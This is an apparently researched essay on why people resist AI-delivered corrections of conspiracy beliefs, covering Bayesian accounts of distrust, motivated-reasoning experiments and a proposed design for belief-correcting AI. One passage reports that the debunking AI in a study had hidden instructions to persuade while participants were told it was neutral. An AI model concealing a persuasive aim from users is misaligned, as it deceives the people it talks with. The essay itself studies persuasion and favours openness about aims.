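In the example, trust in the AI does not depend on the theory, but some theories imply that the AI is unreliable. Suppose a person thinks that a secret elite controls the large technology companies. They give an AI from one of those companies a 10% chance of being reliable if the theory is true and a 90% chance if it is false.

The report then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73 if the theory is true, nearly the 0.8 it has if the theory is false. Belief in the theory falls from 80% to about 78%. It would have fallen to 46% for a person who gave the AI a 90% chance of being reliable whether or not the theory is true. These two people may trust AI equally for recipes and tax questions, so a general question about trust in AI could easily fail to show the difference.

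The belief can even grow stronger. Suppose an AI controlled by the elite would be *certain* to deny the theory. The probability of a denial if the theory is true then rises to 0.91, and belief goes up from 80% to 82%. This backfire requires no motivated reasoning. The person thinks an AI controlled by the elite is more likely to deny the theory than an honest one, so they treat the denial as weak evidence for the theory.

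*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) puts such cases into a general framework. A central belief makes predictions only together with auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions that connect it to what people observe. When a prediction fails, either the central belief or an auxiliary hypothesis must be wrong. When Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet, which turned out to be Neptune. When Mercury also moved unexpectedly, the astronomer Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's new theory of gravity later explained Mercury's motion.

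If *h* is the central belief, *a* the auxiliary hypothesis, and *d* an observation that rules out both being true together, Gershman uses this formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

P(h, after d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a, if h)] / [1 − P(a, if h) × P(h)].

In our example, *h* is the theory and *a* is the assumption that the AI is reliable. If a person's belief in the theory starts at 80%, the formula gives a new belief of 29% when their trust in the AI is 90%, and 74% when their trust is 30%. Belief approached these limits after many reports because the formula applies to evidence that a reliable AI could not present if the theory were true.

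Under the formula, firm beliefs also lose less, because a firm believer finds it more plausible that the AI is wrong. With trust of 30%, a belief at 50% falls to 41%, but a belief at 95% falls only to 93%. Gershman stresses that this protection follows from rational inference and needs no directional goal. The most certain people didn't show this protection in the debunking experiments, perhaps because they don't mean their ratings as exact probabilities.

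#### The price of protection

An auxiliary hypothesis can explain away counterevidence only if it is plausible enough. Gershman gives the example of Holocaust deniers, who have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they answer that the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why immigration statistics don't show this, and then why someone falsified the statistics. If each of four such claims has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 24%. A person who updated correctly would count this low probability against the denial.

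The formula assumes that an unreliable AI would always produce evidence this good. Gershman argues that people do tend to think this way, preferring a few causes that fully explain what they see. If an unreliable AI would only sometimes produce such evidence, the central belief should fall further than the formula implies.

People also invent exceptions when they have nothing to protect. In one of three experiments, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, 2025) gave 62 people everyday rules and facts that led to a false prediction. For example, worried people find it hard to concentrate, and a certain person is worried, but that person concentrates well. About 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify changed the general rule, often by adding an exception, such as that the worried person might have good ways of coping. The participants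 were supposed to accept the new information, so the experiment didn't test distrust. But it suggests that someone who explains away counterevidence may be doing what people ordinarily do with surprising facts.

### Why the two accounts are hard to tell apart

Psychologists have often inferred motivated reasoning from experiments in which people judge the same evidence differently depending on its conclusion. In an outcome-switching design, for example, half the participants read that a study found gun control reduces crime, and the other half read that the same study found it increases crime. If supporters of gun control rate the study more highly when it agrees with them, they appear biased.

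Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the inference to politically motivated reasoning often fails. Switching a study's conclusion changes how welcome the study is, but also how well it fits what the person already believes. The same objection applies to party-cue designs, in which researchers attribute identical information to different parties. Someone may think their own party is better informed, and so give its statements more weight without wanting them to be true. Both designs therefore violate the assumption that the treatment affects reasoning only through motivation.

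The earlier example shows how large this problem can be. A person with 80% belief in the theory and 90% trust in the AI hears counterevidence, and their trust falls to 73%. If the AI had supported the theory instead, with the probabilities for a reliable AI reversed, trust would have fallen only to 88%. An unbiased person would therefore rate the same AI 15 points more reliable when it agreed with them.

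Some results from debunking dialogues could reflect either motivated reasoning or reasonable resistance. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked people before the dialogue whether the arguments they had heard against their theory were weak or unconvincing. The effect of the dialogue was 3.5 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of agreement (p = .017). People who dismiss every objection to a cherished belief would agree, but so would people who had heard only poor objections, or who had a good reason for their belief that nobody had yet answered.

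The same group looked at actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to revise beliefs in line with evidence, among 623 people from the January 2024 experiment. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether what you believe to be true matters more than evidence against it. The dialogue's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness, though people one standard deviation below the average still changed by 12.2 points more than the control group. Open-mindedness is closer to a measure of motivation, but the evidence for this relationship is weak, with a Bayes factor of 1.09, meaning the data were almost as probable without it. The participants filled in the questionnaire at the follow-up, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

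A Bayesian explanation can also make almost any response look rational if researchers see the result before choosing which beliefs about the source to assume. Gershman replies that the theory makes a definite prediction once researchers measure a person's prior belief and how probable that person thinks the evidence is under each hypothesis. Earlier tests of this kind usually found that people used both but didn't combine them exactly as the theory requires. When Gershman wrote, nobody had systematically tested the prediction for auxiliary hypotheses.

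### Designs that separate motivation from distrust

An experiment can isolate motivation by giving people a message from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. Thaler (2020) did this with about 1,000 Americans in *The Fake News Effect*. Participants answered factual questions, including one about the effect of refugees on violent crime, with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message that the true answer was higher or lower than theirs. The message came at random from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants had to judge which.

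Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to lie on either side should expect "higher" and "lower" equally often from both sources. The message therefore gives them no information about which source sent it. Thaler describes a motivated person's judgement as

log odds of truth after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × motive.

The motive is how much more attractive the message is if true than if false, and φ is how susceptible the person is to such motives. The design makes the likelihood ratio 1, so its logarithm is zero. Any difference in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages must then come from the last term or from people misunderstanding the task.

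Participants thought that messages favouring their party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it. The difference was statistically significant on eight of nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics was between the two. A preregistered replication a year later had the same result. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that would have corrected them.

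This is good evidence that motivation affects trust in a source. But the messages contained no arguments or facts to examine, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the bias would remain in a detailed conversation. In our example, a loss of trust this large would have a modest effect. If wishful thinking lowered someone's trust in the AI from 60% to 51%, their belief would fall from 80% to 69% instead of 66%.

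A direct test would change the motivation itself. Merola writes in the conference paper *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree on the need for this, but argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly. A study could choose a factual question on which participants have no opinion, and promise a random half of them a bonus if a certain answer turns out to be true. The bonus would make them want that answer to be true without making it more likely. All participants would then hear the same counterevidence from an AI. If those promised the bonus changed their minds less, distrust or prior belief could not explain the difference.

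Researchers can also change trust without changing motivation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), some participants learned how accurate an AI was at judging whether someone was over 21. After the AI recommended "over 21", they rated it 5.8 percentage points more likely to be accurate than uninformed participants did. Yet the two groups updated their own judgements similarly. This could mean that people don't act on what they say about an AI's accuracy. But the gap is also small enough that even perfect Bayesians would have updated only slightly differently.

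A stronger test would create larger differences in trust. *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication* (Yuan, Allott and Kissine) describes a design in which 180 people see an AI and a human disagree about general knowledge. Some participants are told that the AI is more accurate, some are told that the human is, and some are told nothing. If people care only about accuracy, an AI and a human with the same record should be equally convincing.

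### Backfire and hostile wording

In the 2010 article that made the backfire effect famous, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that reading a correction made some conservatives more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction. According to Velez and Liu, a later analysis of the data traced the effect to conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. Researchers often attributed such results to motivated reasoning, since people who argue against a correction may remind themselves of reasons for their belief.

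Later studies mostly failed to find the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it disputes. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not reproduce it. Other large experiments found that people with opposing views usually moved toward the evidence by about the same amount. But researchers chose the issues in these studies, and many participants may not have cared enough about them to defend their views.

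Velez and Liu met this objection by asking people to name an issue they cared deeply about and their position on it. A version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, then wrote arguments about that position. In the second experiment, people were 96% certain of their positions on average, compared with 65% for an issue they said they had no strong opinion about. These positions were attitudes, such as support for free college tuition, so the experiments tested whether attitudes hardened rather than whether correcting false beliefs backfired.

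| Experiment | Arguments | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short and fairly neutral: for, against or mixed | 1,782 | No change in strength; slightly less certainty in one of four comparisons |
| 2 | The same, a week after the first rating | 1,137 | No change in strength; less certainty, mainly when people were asked to be accurate |
| 3 | A passionate but civil paragraph against | 2,000 recruited | Strength 0.51 points lower on a 7-point scale |
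| 4 | A hostile paragraph against | 2,017 recruited | Attitudes more extreme, and people more willing to defend them |
| 5 | A civil or a hostile paragraph against | 1,922 recruited | Civil: less willing to defend them. Hostile: more extreme |

In their first two experiments, Velez and Liu encouraged motivated reasoning by telling some participants not to worry about whether the arguments were accurate and to think about what they meant in light of their existing beliefs. In the first experiment, people responded dismissively to 9% of the arguments when all the arguments supported their view, and to 25% when all opposed it. They also spent slightly longer on the opposing ones. So they argued back, as Taber and Lodge predicted, but their attitudes didn't harden.

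In the third experiment, the AI wrote in the first person as someone who strongly disagreed. Participants' attitudes weakened by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The most politically knowledgeable participants changed 0.43 points more than the least knowledgeable, although theories of motivated reasoning usually predict that the most knowledgeable people are best at resisting.

#### What the hostile arguments did

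In the fourth experiment, Velez and Liu told the model to use emotional language to attack what the person had written. To someone who wanted free public universities, it wrote, "It is time to stop expecting handouts". They also replaced the rating scales, because so many participants had already given the highest possible answers. The new questions asked whether people would defend their position in situations such as a public interview, and whether they would make sacrifices to support it. Compared with people who read an unrelated text, those who read the attack scored 0.19 points higher on defence and 0.18 points higher on extremity, the measure of willingness to make sacrifices.

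The fifth experiment compared hostile and civil paragraphs directly. The hostile paragraph raised extremity by 0.20 points, but this time it had no effect on defence (−0.02). The civil paragraph lowered defence by 0.22 points and raised extremity by 0.09, though the rise in extremity could easily be chance. Velez and Liu conclude that vitriolic arguments are uniquely polarising. The evidence for this is somewhat weak, because the two paragraphs' effects on extremity differed by only 0.11 points and each had a standard error of 0.07. The evidence is clearer that the civil paragraph lowered defence and the hostile one did not.

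*Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* supports the same general pattern, as its title indicates. Its experiments used the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law passed under Barack Obama, to test whether partisans resist unwelcome information in general or mainly under particular conditions.

Motivated reasoning is only one explanation for the effect of hostility. Velez and Liu suggest that people may respond to aggression with aggression. An insult is also a reason to trust the speaker less, which would explain why people moved less but not why some became more extreme. People may also have learned something about their opponents from the attack. Someone who discovers how much contempt some people have for free tuition may reasonably decide that the cause needs more active supporters, without becoming any surer that it is right.

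Debunking dialogues are much closer to the civil arguments, since the AI is polite even when participants expect a debate. This makes them a poor test of whether counterevidence can backfire. An AI that mocked people for their theories might get a different result with the same facts.

### Whether a belief that never changes is a belief

Some philosophers would deny that a state no evidence could change is a belief. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues that people must be able to revise their beliefs in response to relevant counterevidence, using the mental abilities they currently have. On this view, a state that someone can't revise in this way is something else, such as a supposition or a pretence. Helton accepts that this excludes some states we ordinarily call beliefs.

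This is a claim about what beliefs are. Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier version that appeared online with a commentary by the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, distinguishes it from the claim that beliefs *ought* to respond to evidence. A stubborn person may meet the first requirement but violate the second. Van Leeuwen draws a related distinction between factual beliefs and what he calls religious credences, which guide behaviour in sacred settings and express who people are, but don't respond to evidence in the same way.

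Delusions are a difficult case for such views. A patient may keep a delusion despite direct contrary evidence and invent strange explanations for that evidence. Many philosophers have concluded either that delusions aren't beliefs or that beliefs don't have to respond to evidence. In *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, Flores (2021) rejects both conclusions. She argues that patients have the capacity to respond to evidence, but other factors mask it. These factors stop the capacity from showing, just as foam packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when someone drops it.

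In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores argues that anyone who holds a belief has the capacity to update it rationally on the evidence. This is compatible with much resistance, since fear, loyalty or distrust could mask the capacity in a conspiracy believer for years.

For this reason, an unchanged rating after one conversation can't settle whether someone really holds a belief. They might have the capacity to respond to evidence but show it only if the evidence came from a friend, or if they had less to lose. A changed rating is more informative. Someone who drops a theory because an AI has answered their reasons evidently had that capacity, so their earlier state meets the condition that Helton and Flores set.

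#### Beliefs held for social ends

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and the philosopher Dan Williams explain resistance by the social purpose a belief serves. Costello and colleagues cite their work for the view that some beliefs are commitments or rationalisations that signal group membership rather than attempts to find the truth. An extreme belief can be a good signal because expressing it carries a social risk. Someone who announces that the government is run by criminals may lose friends outside the group, which shows those inside it that they are serious. If they gave up the belief at the first good argument, it would be a poor sign of their loyalty.

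If people hold a belief for social reasons rather than because of the evidence, a factual conversation should have little effect on it. Many believers in the debunking experiments did change their ratings, so social motives can't fully explain their beliefs. But the dialogues were private, and a person might concede a point to an AI and go on repeating the theory to friends. Researchers could test for a social motive by telling a random half of participants that other believers will see their final rating. A smaller change in that half would be evidence of such a motive, because both halves would have heard the same sort of evidence from the same AI.

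Identity-protective reasoning may even be useful. Flores argues that it lets different groups go on testing different beliefs, which helps if the evidence everyone has is misleading. A theory that looks wrong today may turn out to be right, and somebody has to take it seriously long enough to find out. The argument is strongest for open questions and weaker for the belief that the moon landing was faked, which people have had over fifty years to test.

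### How much room is left for motivation

The debunking dialogues are strong evidence against the claim that conspiracy believers ignore counterevidence. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, 23% of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after a full dialogue, compared with 1.5% after a control conversation. Familiarity with opposing arguments didn't noticeably reduce the effect, as it should have if years of defending a theory had made people immune to evidence. Costello and colleagues conclude that their results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of motivated reasoning. Most of the effect disappeared when the AI couldn't use evidence, which supports their conclusion.

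A weaker role for motivation fits the data well. Beliefs that people call important seem to change somewhat less, and debunking dialogues about antisemitic theories had less effect on people who disliked Jews. Resistance to unwelcome conclusions would explain both results, although strong prior beliefs could also produce them. People also had little reason to feel attacked, since they were talking privately with a polite AI and many of the theories had no connection to a political or religious group.

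We can't tell from the average change how much motivation held people back. In Study 2, belief fell by about 13 points more than in the control group, from a starting level of about 80. In the example with the unreliable AI, an unbiased person who trusts the AI 56% should lower their belief from 80% to 67%. But a person who trusts it 90% should lower theirs to 46%, so a drop of only 13 points would mean that something had blocked more than half of the change. The same average could come from unbiased people who trusted the AI moderately or from people who trusted it more but didn't want to be wrong.

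To distinguish motivated reasoning from reasonable distrust, researchers would need to know how much each person trusts the AI on the subject they are about to discuss. Measuring general trust in AI isn't enough, because a believer may expect it to be honest about everything except the alleged conspiracy. It would be better to ask, "If your theory were true, how likely is it that this AI would tell you so?"

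## What people say when they are not persuaded

After the evidence-based dialogues in Study 1 of *Just the Facts*, 1,058 believers explained in writing why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them. Belief had fallen by about 11 points on average, but for 474 of them (45%) it had stayed the same or risen. If those 474 didn't change on average, belief among the other 584 must have fallen by about 21 points.

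Not all of the 474 were resisting. Some held beliefs that may be true, and others may have become slightly less confident but put the slider back in the same place. Researchers can't tell from the ratings who considered the evidence and rejected it, so they have turned to what people wrote.

### Reading the conversations and asking afterwards

*'Stupid robot' or 'enlightening, smart technology'?* (2026), by Pete Brown, Claire Wardle and David Scales, uses the public transcripts of the 2024 experiments to examine how and why some participants resisted. It combines statistical modelling with thematic analysis, a close reading that groups recurring ideas. In a later research agenda, Wardle and colleagues use the results to argue that experiments wrongly treat the AI as the same stimulus for everyone. One person may think they are hearing from an expert, while another may read the same reply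 as "scripted corporate messaging". The agenda quotes examples of resistance without counting them, so it doesn't show how common each kind was.

In Study 1, Costello and colleagues asked people whose rating had fallen to explain in a sentence or two what they had found persuasive, and asked the rest why they had not been persuaded. GPT-4o then checked each answer for 15 themes, six kinds of praise and nine criticisms.

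In the evidence-based conditions, people praised the AI's facts or logic, or how it answered doubts, in 34.5% of all explanations. Few of the unpersuaded praised anything, so 54% to 63% of the people whose belief fell must have given this kind of reason. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. About 5% cited the argument that a large conspiracy would be impossible to hide. Some also liked the AI's patience and politeness, but these may have done little to change their minds, since belief fell about as much when the AI dropped most of its friendliness.

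The unpersuaded often complained about information too. They said that the AI's replies lacked depth or evidence, or that the AI was biased.

### Ways of keeping a belief

#### Disputing the evidence

One participant in Study 1 complained that the AI had "made oppositional claims without comprehending my points". Another wrote, "I wanted their sources." Better evidence is most likely to persuade people like these, because they have said what was missing. The second person wanted references, but more facts might not help the first unless they addressed the points that person had made.

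GPT-4o found explicit complaints about missing evidence in only 7.3% of the explanations from the evidence-based conditions. Even if all of these complaints came from people who were not persuaded, only about 16% of that group would have made one.

#### Distrusting the source

Wardle and colleagues quote participants who thought the AI was gullible. One told it that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Another wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, meaning that people attribute an unflattering human quality to a machine and use it as a reason to dismiss the machine's responses. Other participants argued that liberals program all AI chatbots, or described themselves as slow to trust official government sources.

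Some people who are not persuaded object to the AI's judgement, its makers or the institutions it cites, and an answer to one objection may not answer the others. Someone who thinks NASA forged its records has little reason to care about another NASA document. Evidence that doesn't depend on NASA would be more relevant, such as the fact that the Soviet Union didn't dispute the moon landing, even though it would have gained a great deal by exposing a fake.

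Facts about the moon don't address a general distrust of AI. One participant in Study 1 wrote "I have zero trust in AI" and added that the technology "will kill us all". Someone like this might accept the same evidence from a friend or from a document they could check.

People who suspected the AI had an agenda were partly right. Participants in the standard dialogue read that it was neutral, but it had hidden instructions to persuade them. Anyone who sensed this had good reason to be careful, even if they were wrong about who had programmed it and why.

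#### Shifting to another claim

A person can also concede a point and move on to the next one. For example, someone who believes the moon landings were faked might accept that a rod held up the flag, then ask about the missing stars, and then about radiation. Someone with four separate reasons for a belief still has one left after the AI has answered three, so moving on is not necessarily evasive. More evidence should eventually work if the reasons run out, but not if the person invents a new one whenever an old one fails.

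To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask people to list all their reasons before the conversation and then check whether the later objections were on the list. None of the 15 themes in *Just the Facts* covers this kind of shift, so the explanations don't show how often it happened.

#### Appealing to personal experience

Some participants said that the AI overlooked emotion and lived experience. One found it a little cold and wrote that "it felt like I was reading words from a textbook". That complaint is about tone, but people can also offer their experience as evidence. If someone believes in alien visits because they once saw strange lights, a record of a rocket launch visible from the same town that evening might explain what they saw, while general facts about the history of UFO reports don't.

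Personal experience is harder to answer when it supports a broader distrust. Someone whose doctor ignored a serious illness has real evidence that doctors can fail patients, but only weak evidence that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer, since doctors make mistakes whether or not a cure exists. An AI can explain this without denying what happened to the person, but it has to argue about what the experience proves, and more facts about cancer research would not replace that argument.

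#### Agreeing without changing

Some people whose ratings hadn't fallen said they already agreed with the AI, although it had argued against their belief. GPT-4o found this theme in 7.5% of the explanations from the evidence-based conditions and in 12.9% of those from the No Facts condition, where the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Others called the AI persuasive but kept their rating, and a few reported a mistake with the slider. In total, 11.2% of the people whose ratings hadn't fallen praised at least one thing about the AI.

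The AI's manner may have caused some of the confusion. Wardle and colleagues report that in the 2024 transcripts it often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that relies on open questions, affirmation, reflective listening and summaries, although nobody had told it to. A person who reads that their concerns are understandable may conclude that the AI shares them. The AI can correct this misunderstanding by disagreeing more plainly, because the person hasn't yet noticed that there is evidence to weigh. Others may just have been polite, which gives the AI nothing to respond to.

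#### Refusing to continue

A few participants rejected the whole exercise. One wrote "I can't argue with a computer", and another was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Wardle and colleagues warn that such conversations may have strengthened some beliefs and could make people more hostile to AI. They are right that an average fall in belief could hide increases among some participants. But an angry message doesn't show that the belief grew stronger, and increases in belief ratings are evidence that the conversations backfired only if they are more common than after control conversations.

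### How far to trust the explanations

People don't always know why they kept a belief. Someone who kept one to avoid an argument with their family might sincerely write that the AI's evidence was weak. People who explain themselves after giving their second rating may also be trying to justify it. Explanations from people who were persuaded have the same problems, since "it gave me facts" is a more respectable reason for changing one's mind than "I got tired of arguing".

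The questions also affected the answers, because Costello and colleagues asked one group what was persuasive and the other what was not. The first group would naturally offer mostly praise and the second mostly criticism, so we learn little from comparing the two. Comparing answers to the same question is more informative, such as how many of the persuaded mentioned facts and how many mentioned trust.

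The coding also has problems. GPT-4o was given information about whether each person's belief had fallen, which could have influenced how it read an ambiguous answer. It was instructed to leave out a theme when unsure, so some percentages may be too low. Costello and colleagues also found recurring errors. For example, the model sometimes counted "I agree with the AI" as a complaint that the AI hadn't disagreed, and sometimes treated a remark that there was no evidence for the conspiracy as a criticism of the AI's evidence.

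The explanations still reflect real differences between the conversations. GPT-4o had no information about which version of the dialogue a person had received, yet complaints about missing evidence were more than twice as common in No Facts (18.1%) as in the other conditions (7.3%). Complaints that the AI was off topic or superficial were over five times as common (24.1% against 4.3%), and praise for facts and logic was much rarer (5.2% against 34.5%). Fewer people in No Facts lowered their ratings, so fewer were asked what had persuaded them, but that probably explains only part of such a large difference in praise.

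People whose belief changed less were also more likely to express mixed feelings. Among those whose belief fell by 20 points or less, 22% included a criticism, compared with 6% of those whose belief fell further. Some people with small falls said the AI had not persuaded them. Their ratings may have moved by chance, in which case what they said was more accurate than the change in their ratings.

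### Trust, open-mindedness and earlier arguments

Answers given before the conversation avoid some of these problems, because people can't use them to justify a rating they haven't yet given. Costello and colleagues tested several such answers as moderators after seeing the data. The table shows the estimated fall in belief after a full dialogue, relative to control, for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each measure. Open-mindedness is the only measure that people reported after the conversation.

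| Measure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 11 | 17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 12 | 20 |
| Had seriously considered being wrong | 11 | 16 |
| Had met many counterarguments | 14 | 12 |
| Had found earlier counterarguments weak | 16 | 9 |

The evidence is strongest for trust, because the researchers could combine Study 2 with both 2024 experiments, for a total of 2,594 people. Everyone had rated the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. Each additional point of trust was associated with 2.1 points more change in belief (interval 1.1 to 3.2). The estimate ranged from 1.2 to 3.0 in the separate experiments, a spread that could easily be due to chance.

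Even so, belief fell by 10.7 points among people with low trust. "Low" means an answer of about 3, or "somewhat disagree", so this isn't the effect on people who reject AI completely. Extending the same linear trend to an answer of 1 gives a fall of about 7 points. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that AI's arguments can still shift the beliefs of many people who say they distrust it.

It is less certain that trust itself causes the difference, because nobody randomly assigned people to trust AI, and people who trust it may also be more trusting of scientists or more used to reading long replies. The question about trust was also too general to detect people who distrust AI only on the theory under discussion.

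About 12 days after the dialogue, people answered the questionnaire on open-minded thinking, so being persuaded could have affected their answers. In that case, the debunking group should have scored higher than the control group, but the two scored almost the same (d = 0.04). This makes such an effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. Scores might have risen among persuaded people and fallen among people who had defended their belief, leaving the average unchanged.

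Study 2 avoids this difficulty with a question asked before the dialogue. People rated how much they agreed that they had seriously considered that their belief might be wrong. The effect was 2.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in agreement, which fits the result for open-mindedness. But the interval ran from 0.1 to 5.4, and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

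People who called the counterarguments they had met earlier weak changed their minds less than other people did. This is more puzzling, because if they had said so only because they had met poor counterarguments, the AI's better ones should have been new to them and changed their minds more. They may have had a habit of dismissing objections or good reasons for their belief, the two explanations already mentioned, or they may have met so many bad arguments that they had stopped expecting good ones. This result was also no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests, so there may be no pattern to explain.

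Better evidence would help only in some of these cases. To find out how many unpersuaded people are hard to please in general, researchers could have them judge arguments about theories they don't care about, and compare their judgements with those of other readers. People who found strong arguments weak even on those theories would probably be hard to please in general. For people who judged those arguments fairly, the problem would lie in the particular belief or in the case against it.

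### Distrust that researchers created

Researchers have to create distrust to learn whether it causes resistance, as in the political bias experiment mentioned earlier. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. A random quarter first read a strong warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, with a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a politician from that party. Each person then discussed their misconception with ChatGPT for three rounds.

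Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points after the strong warning. The strong warning therefore made the fall 28% smaller (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view was also lower, at 22.1% instead of 34.4%. The experiment had no control conversation about another subject, so both falls in agreement probably include some regression to the mean. If so, the warning removed slightly more than 28% of the effect of the counterevidence.

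DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a language model compare the transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign of greater dismissiveness. The researchers had expected that warned people might write less or dismiss the AI's arguments. They think the result fits motivated reasoning best, since people seemed to be defending their side. But learning that a source may be slanted is a good reason to question it more closely, so reasonable distrust could also explain the transcripts.

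Lower trust doesn't always have this effect. In *The persuasive power of large language models ...* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 Americans debated either government surveillance or social media with GPT-4o, which the researchers introduced as a new American or Chinese model. People initially trusted the "Chinese" model's intentions less, though not its abilities. A language model coded all 1,209 of the participants' messages for concessions, counterarguments and insults to the AI. The label made no detectable difference to any of these, or to how far attitudes moved.

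One possible explanation is that the bias warning gave people reason to expect slanted answers on the subject they were about to discuss, while a Chinese company has no obvious stake in whether social media makes Americans stupid. But the company may have a stake in a debate about surveillance, and the two experiments also differ in size and in what they measured.

The warned participants argued more, which gave ChatGPT more objections to answer. Their misconceptions still weakened considerably, but less than those of people who had read no warning, so ChatGPT's answers didn't fully offset their distrust.

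## Designing AI systems that correct beliefs

More evidence persuades only some of the people who still hold a belief after seeing counterevidence. An AI system meant to correct false beliefs should therefore find out why a person disagrees before it argues. The AIs in the debunking experiments mostly didn't do this, because they had to argue against whatever the person believed.

The research suggests a more careful sequence, in which the system first establishes the exact claim and the person's reasons for believing it, checks how much of the claim is true, and finds out whether any of the person's attitudes depend on it. The system would then answer with specific evidence, state how certain that evidence is, be open about its aim, and stop when evidence can't settle the remaining disagreement. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. Randomised experiments support some steps, but others are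 little more than reasonable guesses.

Suppose a man tells such a system that MKUltra continues today. The CIA's drug experiments were real, so the system has to correct him without denying that they happened.

### Establishing the claim and the reasons

The system should first summarize the person's belief in one sentence and ask whether the summary is accurate. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues excluded 88 people, about 9% of those still eligible, because they said the AI's summary of their belief was inaccurate. A system that skipped this question would argue with such people about something they don't quite believe.

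The evidence for asking people why they hold a belief is good but indirect. Dialogues about the Trump and Kirk shootings worked better than a fact sheet, but no experiment has given people the same arguments with and without tailoring. In *Beyond Evidence*, Hsu, Chang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play believers and non-believers of news claims. Explanations that took account of a believer's chain of reasoning seemed better to audiences inclined to believe the misinformation. The study measured perceived quality, so it doesn't show that anyone would change their mind.

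The man's claim could mean that the CIA never closed MKUltra, that it runs a successor under another name, or that some agency still experiments on people without their consent. When the AI asks, he says he means a successor. He has read declassified files about the experiments, he knows the CIA destroyed most of the MKUltra records, and he heard a podcast guest who claimed to have been a test subject in 2005. He is 100% sure MKUltra took place and 85% sure a successor exists.

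### Checking how much of the claim is true

Users can adopt an AI system's factual errors. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people political headlines with fact-checks by a language model. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not make participants better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. The model's fact-checks lowered belief in true headlines that it had labelled false, and raised belief in false headlines that it was unsure about.

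That model is now very old, but accuracy is still a problem. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that leading models did poorly at making fine distinctions about how accurate a claim was, even with web search. They did better when researchers gave them carefully chosen evidence. These results are good support for checking the claim first and for giving the system a library of reliable sources to check it against.

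In the MKUltra conversation, the AI would divide the claim into parts:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA gave people drugs without their knowledge | Documents and testimony | Concede it |
| Some of the work continued under another name, MKSEARCH, into the early 1970s | Documents and testimony | Concede it |
| The podcast guest was a test subject in 2005 | One person's account | Ask what would confirm it |
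| A successor exists today | No public document or confirmed witness | Argue that 85% is too confident |

### Finding out whether an attitude rests on it

This step matters only when the goal is to change an attitude as well as a belief. In the experiment by Liu, Velez and Clifford that supports it, correcting a focal belief changed attitudes more than correcting a distal one. Other teams have not yet repeated the experiment.

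Suppose the man also says he distrusts psychiatrists because of MKUltra. The AI can ask whether he would trust them if the CIA had stopped in the 1970s. If he says no, because psychiatrists did experiment on patients for the programme, his distrust is based on the part that is true. Talking him out of his belief in the successor would then do little to change his opinion of psychiatrists.

A user's answer should help the system understand them, but it shouldn't determine which belief the system challenges. A system that chooses which beliefs to correct by how much the corrections would change someone's attitudes is campaigning, even if every correction is accurate.

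### Answering with specific evidence and stating uncertainty

The evidence is strongest for this step, since debunking dialogues lost most of their effect when the AI couldn't use facts and arguments. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested how detailed and confident the answers should be. Their 304 American participants each judged 24 statements, half factual and half opinions from the forum ChangeMyView. They rated each statement from 0 to 100, read one AI answer, and then rated the statement again.

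The less detailed answers contained one fact and one source, and the more detailed ones had at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. The answers came in three tones: hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, and emphatic ("undoubtedly"). The AI was always right about factual statements, though participants didn't know this. It supported participants' opinions half the time and opposed them the other half.

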